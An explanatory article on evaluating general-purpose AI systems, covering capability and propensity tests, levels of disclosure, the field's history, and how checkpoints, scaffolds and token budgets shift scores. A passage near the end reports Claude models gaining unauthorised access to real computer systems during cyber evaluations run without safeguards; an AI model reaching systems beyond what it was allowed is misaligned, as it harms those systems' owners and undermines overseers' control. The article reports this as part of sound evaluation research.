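# Evaluating general-purpose AI systems: how it is done, and whether developers should publish their methods

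## What it means to evaluate a general-purpose AI system

Evaluating a general-purpose AI system, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, means testing it to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Developers test their models before and after release, and the results inform decisions about whether a model is ready for the public and which safeguards it needs. Governments, customers and outside researchers also rely on these results, usually without having seen the tests. People disagree about how much of the testing developers should show them.

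A general-purpose AI system is one meant to handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks its makers did not foresee. Those unforeseen tasks cause most of the difficulty in evaluating it. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, included them in the definition some years before chatbots became a mass product. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines such a system as one that can serve a variety of purposes and is based on a general-purpose AI model, the trained network that companies can build into many different products. In everyday speech, people use "model" for both the network and the system.

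A chess program is easy to test compared with a general-purpose AI system. It has one task, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a few hundred games against opponents of known strength yield a rating that predicts later games well. A spam filter is harder to test because spammers change their habits, but its maker can still take a large sample of last month's mail, ask people to label it, and count the filter's mistakes. In both cases, the test is a sample of the work the program will do. The EU AI Act reflects this idea by defining a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies.

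Nobody can draw a representative sample of tasks for a system whose users may ask it next month to draft a will, repair a database or plan an experiment. The tester has to pick some tasks and argue that performance on them is some evidence of performance on the rest. Bieger and colleagues thought it futile to look for a single test, or even a standard battery, that would suit every such system. They were writing about systems that keep learning as they work, but unforeseen tasks pose the same problem for systems that don't.

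### Evaluation, procedure and finding

An evaluation is a planned test from which someone draws a conclusion about what a system can do or tends to do, though usage of the term varies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a single test and "assessment" for the broader judgement about risk, which may also draw on documents and interviews. The distinction is useful because a decision to release a model is almost never based on one test alone.

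The procedure, or method, is everything used to get a result from a system: the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the grading, the comparison group and the analysis. It includes elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a system's full ability. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for much the same concept.

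A finding is the result of an evaluation, either a score or a conclusion that someone draws from scores. Drawing a conclusion from scores is harder than it looks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ministry for innovation and industry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the testers had picked 100 different questions of the same kind, the score could plausibly have been anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may be no better.

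That range covers only chance in the choice of questions, not whether the questions measure the ability the test is named for. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. One such theory, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), is that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Under that theory, a model with a low score may lack the ability, or it may have refused the task or misread the answer format.

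### Capability and propensity

Some evaluations measure a system's capabilities and others measure its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to jobs. It might be very good at finding the most productive arrangement and still favour younger workers whenever it sees their ages. Tests of productivity on anonymous staff lists would not reveal this bias.

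The two also behave differently as quantities. In a standard model from the theory of exams, the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity can do harm by being too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

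P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits that the task allows, and A is a factor that scales the peak to 1. In their example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. Only a system between them takes the second, which has the highest average payoff. In their experiments, measures of both kinds together predicted behaviour better than either alone, though the researchers had induced the tendencies by prompting the models.

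Testers should push a model to do its best when measuring capability, but pushing can distort a propensity test, which should capture the model's ordinary behavior. Safety needs both kinds of test, because the danger from a model that can explain how to make a toxin depends on whether it will do so. Developers do not always label the two consistently. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, whereas many of the tests that developers run for biological or cyber risk measure capability.

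### Who does the testing, and what hangs on it

Most evaluation is internal, meaning that developers test their own models using their own staff. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's systems or reviews the developer's own tests. A review that checks how the developer ran its tests, without rerunning them, is called a methodology review.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has an example of each. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its own tests on the larger model. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed how OpenAI had retrained the model to imitate what a well-funded attacker might do with it. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

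Third-party evaluations vary widely in how much access and independence the evaluators have. In October 2026, METR's staff reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

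A system card, also called a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, and it covers the model's safety tests. Anthropic publishes one with each release and a risk report every three to six months, as it explains in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. Anthropic sets its thresholds under a voluntary policy that it has revised repeatedly since 2023. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

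### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can find errors in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions that biologists follow. Developers test for this skill because, although it is useful in legitimate research, it could also help someone with bad intentions and little training. The developer asks scientists to write 50 protocols and three questions about each, with every question based on a deliberate mistake. It then gives the 150 questions to the model and to twelve specialists. The numbers below are imaginary.

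| Level | What the developer publishes | In the laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conclusion only | "The model is no better than a specialist at finding errors in protocols." |
| 2 | Scores | The model got 44% of 150 questions right; the median specialist got 48%. |
| 3 | A description of the method | Who wrote the protocols, what kinds of mistake they planted, whether the model could search the web, how many attempts it had, who graded the answers and how |
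| 4 | Test items, code and transcripts | All 150 questions with their answers, the grading program, and the full record of what the model wrote |
| 5 | Access to the system itself | Outsiders can put protocols of their own to the model |

At level 1, a reader can only decide whether to believe the developer. At level 2, the reader can do some checking. A score of 44% on 150 questions has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the figures do not rule out that the model is slightly better than the median specialist.

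Level 3 matters because "finding errors in laboratory protocols" can describe several quite different tests. The OpenAI card contains two. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions based on commonly published protocols with egregious errors added, and the median expert scored 42%. TroubleshootingBench has subtle errors in protocols that scientists wrote up from their own bench work and that are not available online, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%. A model that scored 40% on both would therefore be below the median expert on the first test and above roughly four in five experts on the second.

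Other laboratory-protocol benchmarks are designed differently. BioLP-Bench, which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies to a coding model from Meta, requires a model to find the mistake that would make an experiment fail and to ignore harmless changes. For *LabCompiler* (2026), researchers altered 2,000 protocols in four set ways, such as deleting a critical step, and separately collected real errors made by competition teams. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests the related skill of adapting a published protocol to a new experiment; Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and the eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. If a score from any of these benchmarks were labelled only "laboratory protocols", with no description of the method, a reader could not tell which skill it measured.

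At level 4, an outside biologist can find questions whose official answer is wrong, or read the transcripts to see whether the model reached a wrong answer by reasoning or by guessing. At level 5, she no longer depends on the developer's choice of questions.

A developer can reach one level without reaching the level below it. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI published a conclusion, scores and a description of the method, which included 52 protocols with three questions each, independent expert review, and a comparison group of 12 experts with PhDs. It didn't publish the questions, but it let anyone download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so it reached level 5 without level 4. An outsider can give the model her own protocol test but cannot repeat OpenAI's. To match OpenAI's most demanding condition, she would also first have to redo the retraining that imitated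 an attacker.

The same card shows why scores and conclusions should be kept apart. OpenAI used 36.4% as an "indicative threshold" for this one test. Its safeguards depend on whether a model reaches a broader category, "High" capability. After reviewing the testing as a whole, an internal advisory group judged that this model had not reached it. A reader who saw only the 36.4% could easily mistake it for the threshold that determines release.

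### Publishing findings and publishing methods

Asking developers to publish their results is different from asking them to publish their methods, though people often call both "transparency". At Levels 1 and 2, developers disclose results. At Levels 3 and 4, they disclose methods, though transcripts are partly results too. At Level 5, they let outsiders produce their own results.

Evaluation methods and findings about AI systems can be published separately. Romero and colleagues released scoring guides and more than 8,000 test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, but their paper contains no estimate of any AI system's propensity. Findings published without their methods are more familiar. When a company announces that a model is "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built, as Anthropic concedes of its own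 announcements, but the announcement alone leaves out what the tests were.

Treating the two demands as one confuses the argument, because the reasons for secrecy differ. The worry that published questions will end up in the training data of later models is a reason to oppose level 4 but not level 2. A developer that dislikes its score has a motive to hide the finding, but that motive is unrelated to the test's security.

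What developers should disclose also depends on the audience. ISED recommends maximum transparency as the default, with exceptions for hazardous material, attack techniques and test questions that could leak into training. It also distinguishes what evaluators should tell the general public from what they may share with trusted bodies such as governments, and from what the developer needs to fix a fault. OpenAI already worked this way with gpt-oss, giving outside reviewers unpublished details of its training data and test set-up. A developer might likewise describe its protocol test publicly, show the questions to a government institute and give a university laboratory access to the model. The question is therefore both at which level developers should publish and for whom.

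## How evaluating general-purpose AI became a research field

Researchers met to discuss how to test general-purpose AI long before anyone had built a useful example. They worried about how to choose tasks for a system with no fixed purpose and what a score on those tasks would mean. Safety and the question of what evaluators should publish became topics later.

### Performance and intelligence

In August 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a three-day workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on performance metrics for intelligent systems. NASA and the defence research agency DARPA were among the sponsors. NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* lists the topics as how to measure performance, how to evaluate intelligence, and how to relate the two. Relating them is the hard part, since a robot that crosses a test course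 quickly has performed well, but perhaps only because its programmers knew the course.

The chairs, Elena Messina and Alex Meystel, wanted recommendations as well as talks. The timetable in NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2000) reserved the last 20 minutes of each two-hour session for discussion and drafting them. The workshop also produced proceedings, Meystel and Messina's *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*. One contributor was José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who later did much to establish the field.

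The workshop became a series. In a paper on the 2006 meeting, NIST staff wrote that they were working towards "a foundational science of performance evaluation for intelligent systems". By the eleventh workshop, NIST's *2012 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'12) Workshop* described the series as addressing applied problems in fields such as industry and homeland security. In such work, the tester usually knows what the system is for.

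The best-known test of intelligence in general was still Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2014, the organiser of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot named Eugene had passed, having convinced 10 of the 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, called the publicity preposterous, since earlier contests had produced much the same results. He also objected that the test measures resemblance to people, has no gradations and needs human judges, and that a chatbot with no intelligence can game it. He did not blame Turing, who had meant the game as a philosophical argument.

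In 2015, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a workshop on replacing the Turing test, chaired by Gary Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso. The three then edited a special issue of 13 articles on the subject for *AI Magazine*, published in spring 2016.

### Tasks and abilities

Any replacement test has a weakness if developers can see it in advance and build a system to pass it. Hernández-Orallo responded by distinguishing two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, such as translating text or playing chess, and he thought it suited specialised systems. He thought general systems needed ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure what a system could do, or learn to do, on problems it has never faced, by testing for abilities such as inductive reasoning. He acknowledged that the difference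 is one of degree, since a class of tasks can be narrow or broad.

Hernández-Orallo's examples show how task scores can mislead. He wrote that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, it would be fair to say that the research team had beaten Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. If the set of test problems is small and public, a programmer can write a "big switch", a program that recognises each problem and returns a stored solution. Psychologists guard against this by not showing people their tests in advance, but AI researchers seldom took that precaution. Hernández-Orallo recommended very large sets of problems, programs that generate new ones, or at least keeping the problems undisclosed until the test, because publishing them earlier would let programmers store the solutions.

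Ability-oriented evaluation is much harder. In *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, Hernández-Orallo points out that it is unclear what counts as an ability in a machine, and that some programs without intelligence have done reasonably well on IQ tests. Unlike a person, who can usually do many other things too, a program that can continue a difficult number series may do nothing else.

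One alternative was to build tests from mathematics instead of psychology. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so "abababab" has low complexity and a random jumble of letters has high complexity. A tester can rank puzzles by this measure without asking how hard people find them, and can in principle give the same puzzles to people, animals and machines. Another alternative was to list abilities first. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD, proposes 14, chosen because an AI system might have one without another.

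### The workshops of 2016 and 2017

By 2016, researchers had far more tasks to give a system than a few years earlier. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017), a report in *AI Magazine*, describes ten new platforms for training and testing AI. In the Arcade Learning Environment, programs played Atari 2600 games, but there were so few games that systems became overspecialised. Microsoft's Project Malmo let researchers build tasks inside the game Minecraft. OpenAI's Universe offered 1,000 environments in which a program received the pixels on a screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Facebook's CommAI-env used language to give a learner increasingly difficult tasks, including counting problems and questions about memorised lists.

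These platforms made it easy to create tests but came with no guidance on which to create. That was the background to the first workshop on Evaluating General-Purpose AI (EGPAI), held in August 2016 alongside the European Conference on AI in The Hague. The organisers observed in their call for papers that researchers tested most AI systems on specific tasks, while a truly intelligent system should learn many, including some unknown until after its release. They asked whether existing benchmarks could together form a general basis for comparing systems, and whether there could be a theory of tasks or of cognitive abilities. They also asked how an agent's degree of specialisation relates to how quickly it approaches its best performance. Their suggested topics included automatic task generation, IQ tests for computers and the evaluation of "artificial personalities".

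According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the main outcome was a list of problems to solve. Researchers needed to understand how tasks relate to one another, what makes a task difficult, and how much depends on the form in which a system receives information and rewards. Participants also compared how general several algorithms were.

Bieger and colleagues set out the field's problems most fully, in a paper with the headings why, what and how. They began with why people evaluate, because the purpose determines the test. A customer who needs one job done can test the system on that job. A developer looking for faults needs a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses, which an adversary could also use to plan an attack. Anyone who will rely on the system in unforeseen conditions needs evidence that it will behave acceptably there, and good performance on past tasks is not enough.

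They then asked what to measure. Too many evaluators, they thought, looked only at accuracy and ignored the time, energy and prior knowledge a system used. They also wanted measures of three further properties:

- **Adaptivity.** To see whether learning carries over, a tester can train a system on task X, then on task Y, and compare its result on Y with that of a system trained on Y alone.
- **Robustness.** A tester can add more and more noise to the system's inputs and plot how its performance falls.
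- **Understanding.** A system that understands something should be able to predict it, make workable plans involving it, explain it and recreate it. Success at one of these is only a hint.

A final score often gives evaluators too little information. If performance suddenly drops to zero, the system may have broken down, or it may have sensibly stopped and called for help, and only a record of its behaviour will show which. This is an argument for level 4, as described earlier, where outsiders can read transcripts. Bieger and colleagues also pointed out that a system may not attempt the task at all. For example, a child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test might tick the boxes that make a pretty pattern. Evaluators face the same difficulty today when they try to elicit a model's full ability.

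They called for a "task theory" that would let testers build tasks with known properties, adjust their difficulty, and predict how a system with given abilities would behave. They offered no experiments and acknowledged that they could not answer many of their own questions. Some of their measures also don't fully suit current models, because they were designed for systems that keep learning after release.

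The discussion continued in December 2016 at a workshop on machine intelligence at the NIPS conference, now NeurIPS. The organisers' abstract on the NeurIPS website listed abilities that machines still lacked, such as switching quickly between tasks and learning a skill from a few examples. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report that speakers agreed testers should use tasks a system had not met in training and check whether it could recombine old skills to solve a new problem. The speakers disagreed about the importance of language, a few years before training on text produced general-purpose systems. Some could hardly conceive of useful AI without language, while others thought animal intelligence was a more realistic goal.

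The second EGPAI workshop was scheduled for 20 August 2017 in Melbourne, alongside the International Joint Conference on AI. The organisers were Nader Chmait, Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Claes Strannegård and Kristinn Thórisson, one of Bieger's co-authors. Their call, *2nd International Workshop on Evaluating General-Purpose AI* (EGPAI 2017), lists most of the new platforms and gives them as the reason to re-examine evaluation. They planned a session of live demonstrations on the platforms and a panel on autonomous systems, and invited David Dowe of Monash University and Jan Feyereisl of the company GoodAI to speak. Entrants in GoodAI's General AI Challenge, a competition to build systems that learn gradually, could submit short accounts of their methods and the obstacles they had met.

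The topics were nearly the same as in 2016, except that artificial personalities had gone. Neither call listed safety or the publication of results.

### How the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complained that the new platforms amounted to an unstructured collection of tasks, with no clear criteria for including a task or for how much it should count. This matters because an overall score is a weighted average. Hernández-Orallo's 2014 paper gives the formula:

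Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, and the sum runs over every task μ in M. R(π, μ) is the system's result on task μ, and E denotes its expected value, since the same system may do better or worse on another attempt. The weight p(μ) is how much task μ counts, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose two testers each write ten tasks, one set for an office and the other for a laboratory, and count every task equally. Both sets consist of summarising documents, fixing software bugs and planning experiments. The office set has six summaries, three bugs and one experiment. The laboratory set has two summaries, three bugs and five experiments. The results below are imaginary and show the fraction of each kind of task that a system completes.

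| | Summaries | Bugs | Experiments | Office set | Laboratory set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

System A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71 on the office set, well ahead, but 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.43 on the laboratory set, well behind. The systems are the same in both cases, and neither tester has made a mistake. Each tester set the weights implicitly by deciding how many tasks of each kind to write. A small change in those numbers can reverse the order. With five summaries, three bugs and two experiments, System A leads by 0.64 to 0.60, but replacing one summary with an experiment puts it behind by 0.57 to 0.60.

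An evaluator can also report a system's worst or best result instead of the average. System B has the higher worst result (0.6 against 0.2), while System A has the higher best result (0.9 against 0.6). Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who choose the problems used to test their own method may in effect be reporting its best case.

A general-purpose system has no record of typical work on which to base task weights, and proposals for setting them differ. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter suggested giving more weight to tasks that have short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo preferred to weight tasks by difficulty, measured by the complexity of the simplest solution. Another option is to base the weights on the tasks that people and animals face each day. Treating every conceivable problem as equally likely does not help, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method then beats any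 other on average. Hernández-Orallo responds that problems in the real world are not equally likely.

Even with agreed weights, a system with a high average may not be general. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, notes that a system can raise its average by specialising in some tasks without improving on the rest. He defines a general system as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks, so System B is more general than System A. By this definition a system that fails at everything is also general, so he treats generality and ability as separate quantities.

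Separating them in practice is difficult. The variance of a system's results, which is the obvious measure of generality, also depends on how high the scores are. A system that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although each score is just doubled. If the results are pass or fail, the average alone determines the variance. Hernández-Orallo therefore looked at whole groups of systems, as psychologists do with people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman found this link to be weaker among abler people, with an average correlation of 0.47 in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. Hernández-Orallo found no such weakening among programs from a 2015 video-game competition or among simple simulated agents, but no clear evidence of the opposite either. This kind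 of analysis requires every system's result on every task, not just published averages.

### Reporting, danger and the call for a science

Openness was on the agenda by 2020. That September, Hernández-Orallo opened EPAI 2020, a workshop on measuring progress in AI. The organisers had invited papers on replicability, reproducibility and openness, and on the risks of AI progress, including safety and security. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone gave a talk on warning signs of transformative progress.

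*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed; *Science*, 2023) is mainly about how researchers report results. It gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about a third of the time for women with darker skin and less than 1% of the time for men with lighter skin. Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break their results down by the features of the problem that matter, and to publish the result for every test item.

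The table above shows that someone who knows only that System A scored 0.71 and System B 0.60 will choose A, but a laboratory manager who has the results for each kind of task can weight them to fit her own work and choose B. Item-by-item results can't help her with work that the test left out, and they mean little unless she knows what the items were.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave evaluation a different purpose, to find out before release, and even during training, whether a model could cause extreme harm. Its co-authors included Whittlestone and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper proposed testing for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack, manipulation and help with acquiring weapons, and for a model's propensity to use its capabilities to do harm. The results would guide decisions about training, release,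 security and what to tell outsiders. The paper also warned against trusting such evaluations too much.

This purpose requires a different version of the formula. The EGPAI organisers wanted to know how well a system did across many tasks. A developer testing for danger needs to know the best a model can do on a few, since one success at designing a weapon could outweigh any number of failures. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and readers need to know how hard the testers tried to get its best performance.

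By 2025, researchers were again calling for a science of evaluation, as NIST had in its paper on the 2006 workshop. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from industries that have tested for safety longer, such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals. It argued that tests must reflect how a system performs in real use, that researchers must keep refining their measures, and that the field needs institutions and shared norms. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a guide that is one attempt to set such norms.

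### What has become of the early demands

Evaluators have largely met the demand for breadth. They now test models on law, medicine, programming, biology and many other subjects, and some of the tests require a model to operate a computer through its screen, as Universe did in 2016. Developers regularly report tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, and government institutes and independent organisations run such tests too. Developers also use tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training, such as OpenAI's troubleshooting questions about unpublished laboratory protocols.

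Machines have also taken over part of the judging, as Hernández-Orallo recommended in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*. Evaluators often have one model grade another's answers. The grading model is then part of the procedure, and readers can't tell how lenient the grading was unless they know which model the evaluators used and what instructions they gave it.

Researchers are also studying artificial personalities again, now under the name "propensities". The tests of 28 propensities that Romero and colleagues released in 2026 cover much of what "artificial personalities" seems to have meant in the first EGPAI call. Reporting has changed less. Some researchers publish results item by item, but system cards still mostly report averages.

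How to infer a system's abilities from its performance on tasks remains an unsolved problem. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, still relies on Hernández-Orallo's distinction between tasks and abilities. It argues that isolated successes reveal little about how a system will cope with variation or with things going wrong, and it leaves open what evidence would justify inferring an ability. Jo and Wilson's complaint about unstated theories of capability concerns the same problem.

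Nobody has produced the task theory that Bieger and colleagues wanted, either. With such a theory, a tester could calculate how much harder one of OpenAI's two laboratory-protocol tests is than the other. Without it, OpenAI had to give both tests to human experts to get a rough idea of the difference.

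## How a developer's evaluation is carried out

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a criminal with modest skills break into a company's computers. Its staff put together 100 tasks, run the model on them and publish the result that it solved 20%. Any developer testing for this kind of danger has to make a series of choices before it has a number to publish. The first are which threat to test for and which tasks should represent it, and the last is the rule for turning a score into a decision. Readers cannot tell from the 20% figure what the developer chose, and some of the choices have large effects. In 2025, changing only the software around a model raised its score on one test from 42% to 78%.

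### The threat and the tasks

Developers cannot lawfully test a model by breaking into real companies, so testers usually use a "capture-the-flag" exercise instead. A deliberately vulnerable program hides a string of text, and the model passes if it finds the string. These exercises are easy to grade, but a real intruder also has to choose a target, avoid detection and move from one machine to the next. The UK AI Security Institute has a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps and credit for each step completed. A score of 20% could mean that a model found a fifth of the flags in a capture-the-flag exercise or that it completed the first six steps of The Last Ones, and the two results raise different concerns.

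The format of the questions also affects the results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist who studies AI and biosecurity, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test knowledge of geography, but many people who fail the first will pass the second. Similarly, she argues, a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

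Testers also have to decide what counts as failure. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance that accompanies a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks testers to define pass and fail precisely and to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. If only harmful answers counted, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

A fixed definition can still produce odd results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a customer-service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking. The model failed the task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen. How to grade that result depends on whether the evaluator wants to know if the model serves customers well or if it follows a company's rules.

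### The version of the model

One model name can cover many versions. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they can run each one with or without safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Testers usually want the safeguards off for the break-in question, because refusals would hide what the model can do and a determined attacker may find a way around them. They need the safeguards on to learn what an ordinary user could get from the product. For tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

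An evaluation's result can depend on which checkpoint of a model is tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The model's name alone does not identify which checkpoint produced a given result.

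Testing without safeguards is also risky. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet.

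Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, and this setting affects a single checkpoint's safety scores as well as its capability scores. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests whether models notice a harmful goal when its parts are scattered through the material they receive. In the shortest version of the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. A developer could truthfully publish any of these scores. High effort is the natural choice for measuring what a model can do, but publishing only that score here would hide how the model behaves for customers who choose the cheaper, low-effort setting.

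A developer that compares its model with a rival's must choose which version of the rival's model to use. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) examines the launch of Claude 3 Opus, when Anthropic compared Opus with OpenAI's figures for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although newer versions were available. Opus scored lower than the newer GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found results for both models. Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in practice, and did not accuse Anthropic of deceiving anyone.

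### Elicitation and scaffolds

Once testers have a version of the model, they have to decide how much effort to put into eliciting its best performance. They choose the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and the scaffold, which is the software through which a model uses tools and works in repeated steps. Sometimes they also train the model further. All this takes time and money, and testers can never rule out that a little more effort would have raised the score further.

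The jump from 42% to 78% comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. Princeton researchers run it as part of a public leaderboard, using one standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly. In December 2025 Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and they checked and agreed. Sayash Kapoor gave the results for four Claude models in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

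| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 comes first with one scaffold and last with the other, so readers can't correct for the scaffold by adding a fixed number of points to every score. Kapoor was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. He wanted companies to disclose the scaffold behind every result, but most did not.

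Naming the scaffold may not be enough if the testers built it themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and only Opus's reasoning effort differed between them. The smaller model's accuracy was 71% with the scaffolds written at low effort and 86% with those written at the highest effort.

Smaller choices about how to run a test matter when models' scores are close. In 2024, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. As Chan points out, OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but the models it was compared with had not been prompted that way. With the same prompting as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

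The computing budget is easier to measure. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more than the customary allowance on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
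|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Still, a low score on some benchmarks evidently means that the model ran out of budget. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss some of the progress between generations. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models the researchers looked at were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens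 per attempt. If the imaginary developer stopped its model at one million tokens, its 20% result may be due more to the budget than to the model.

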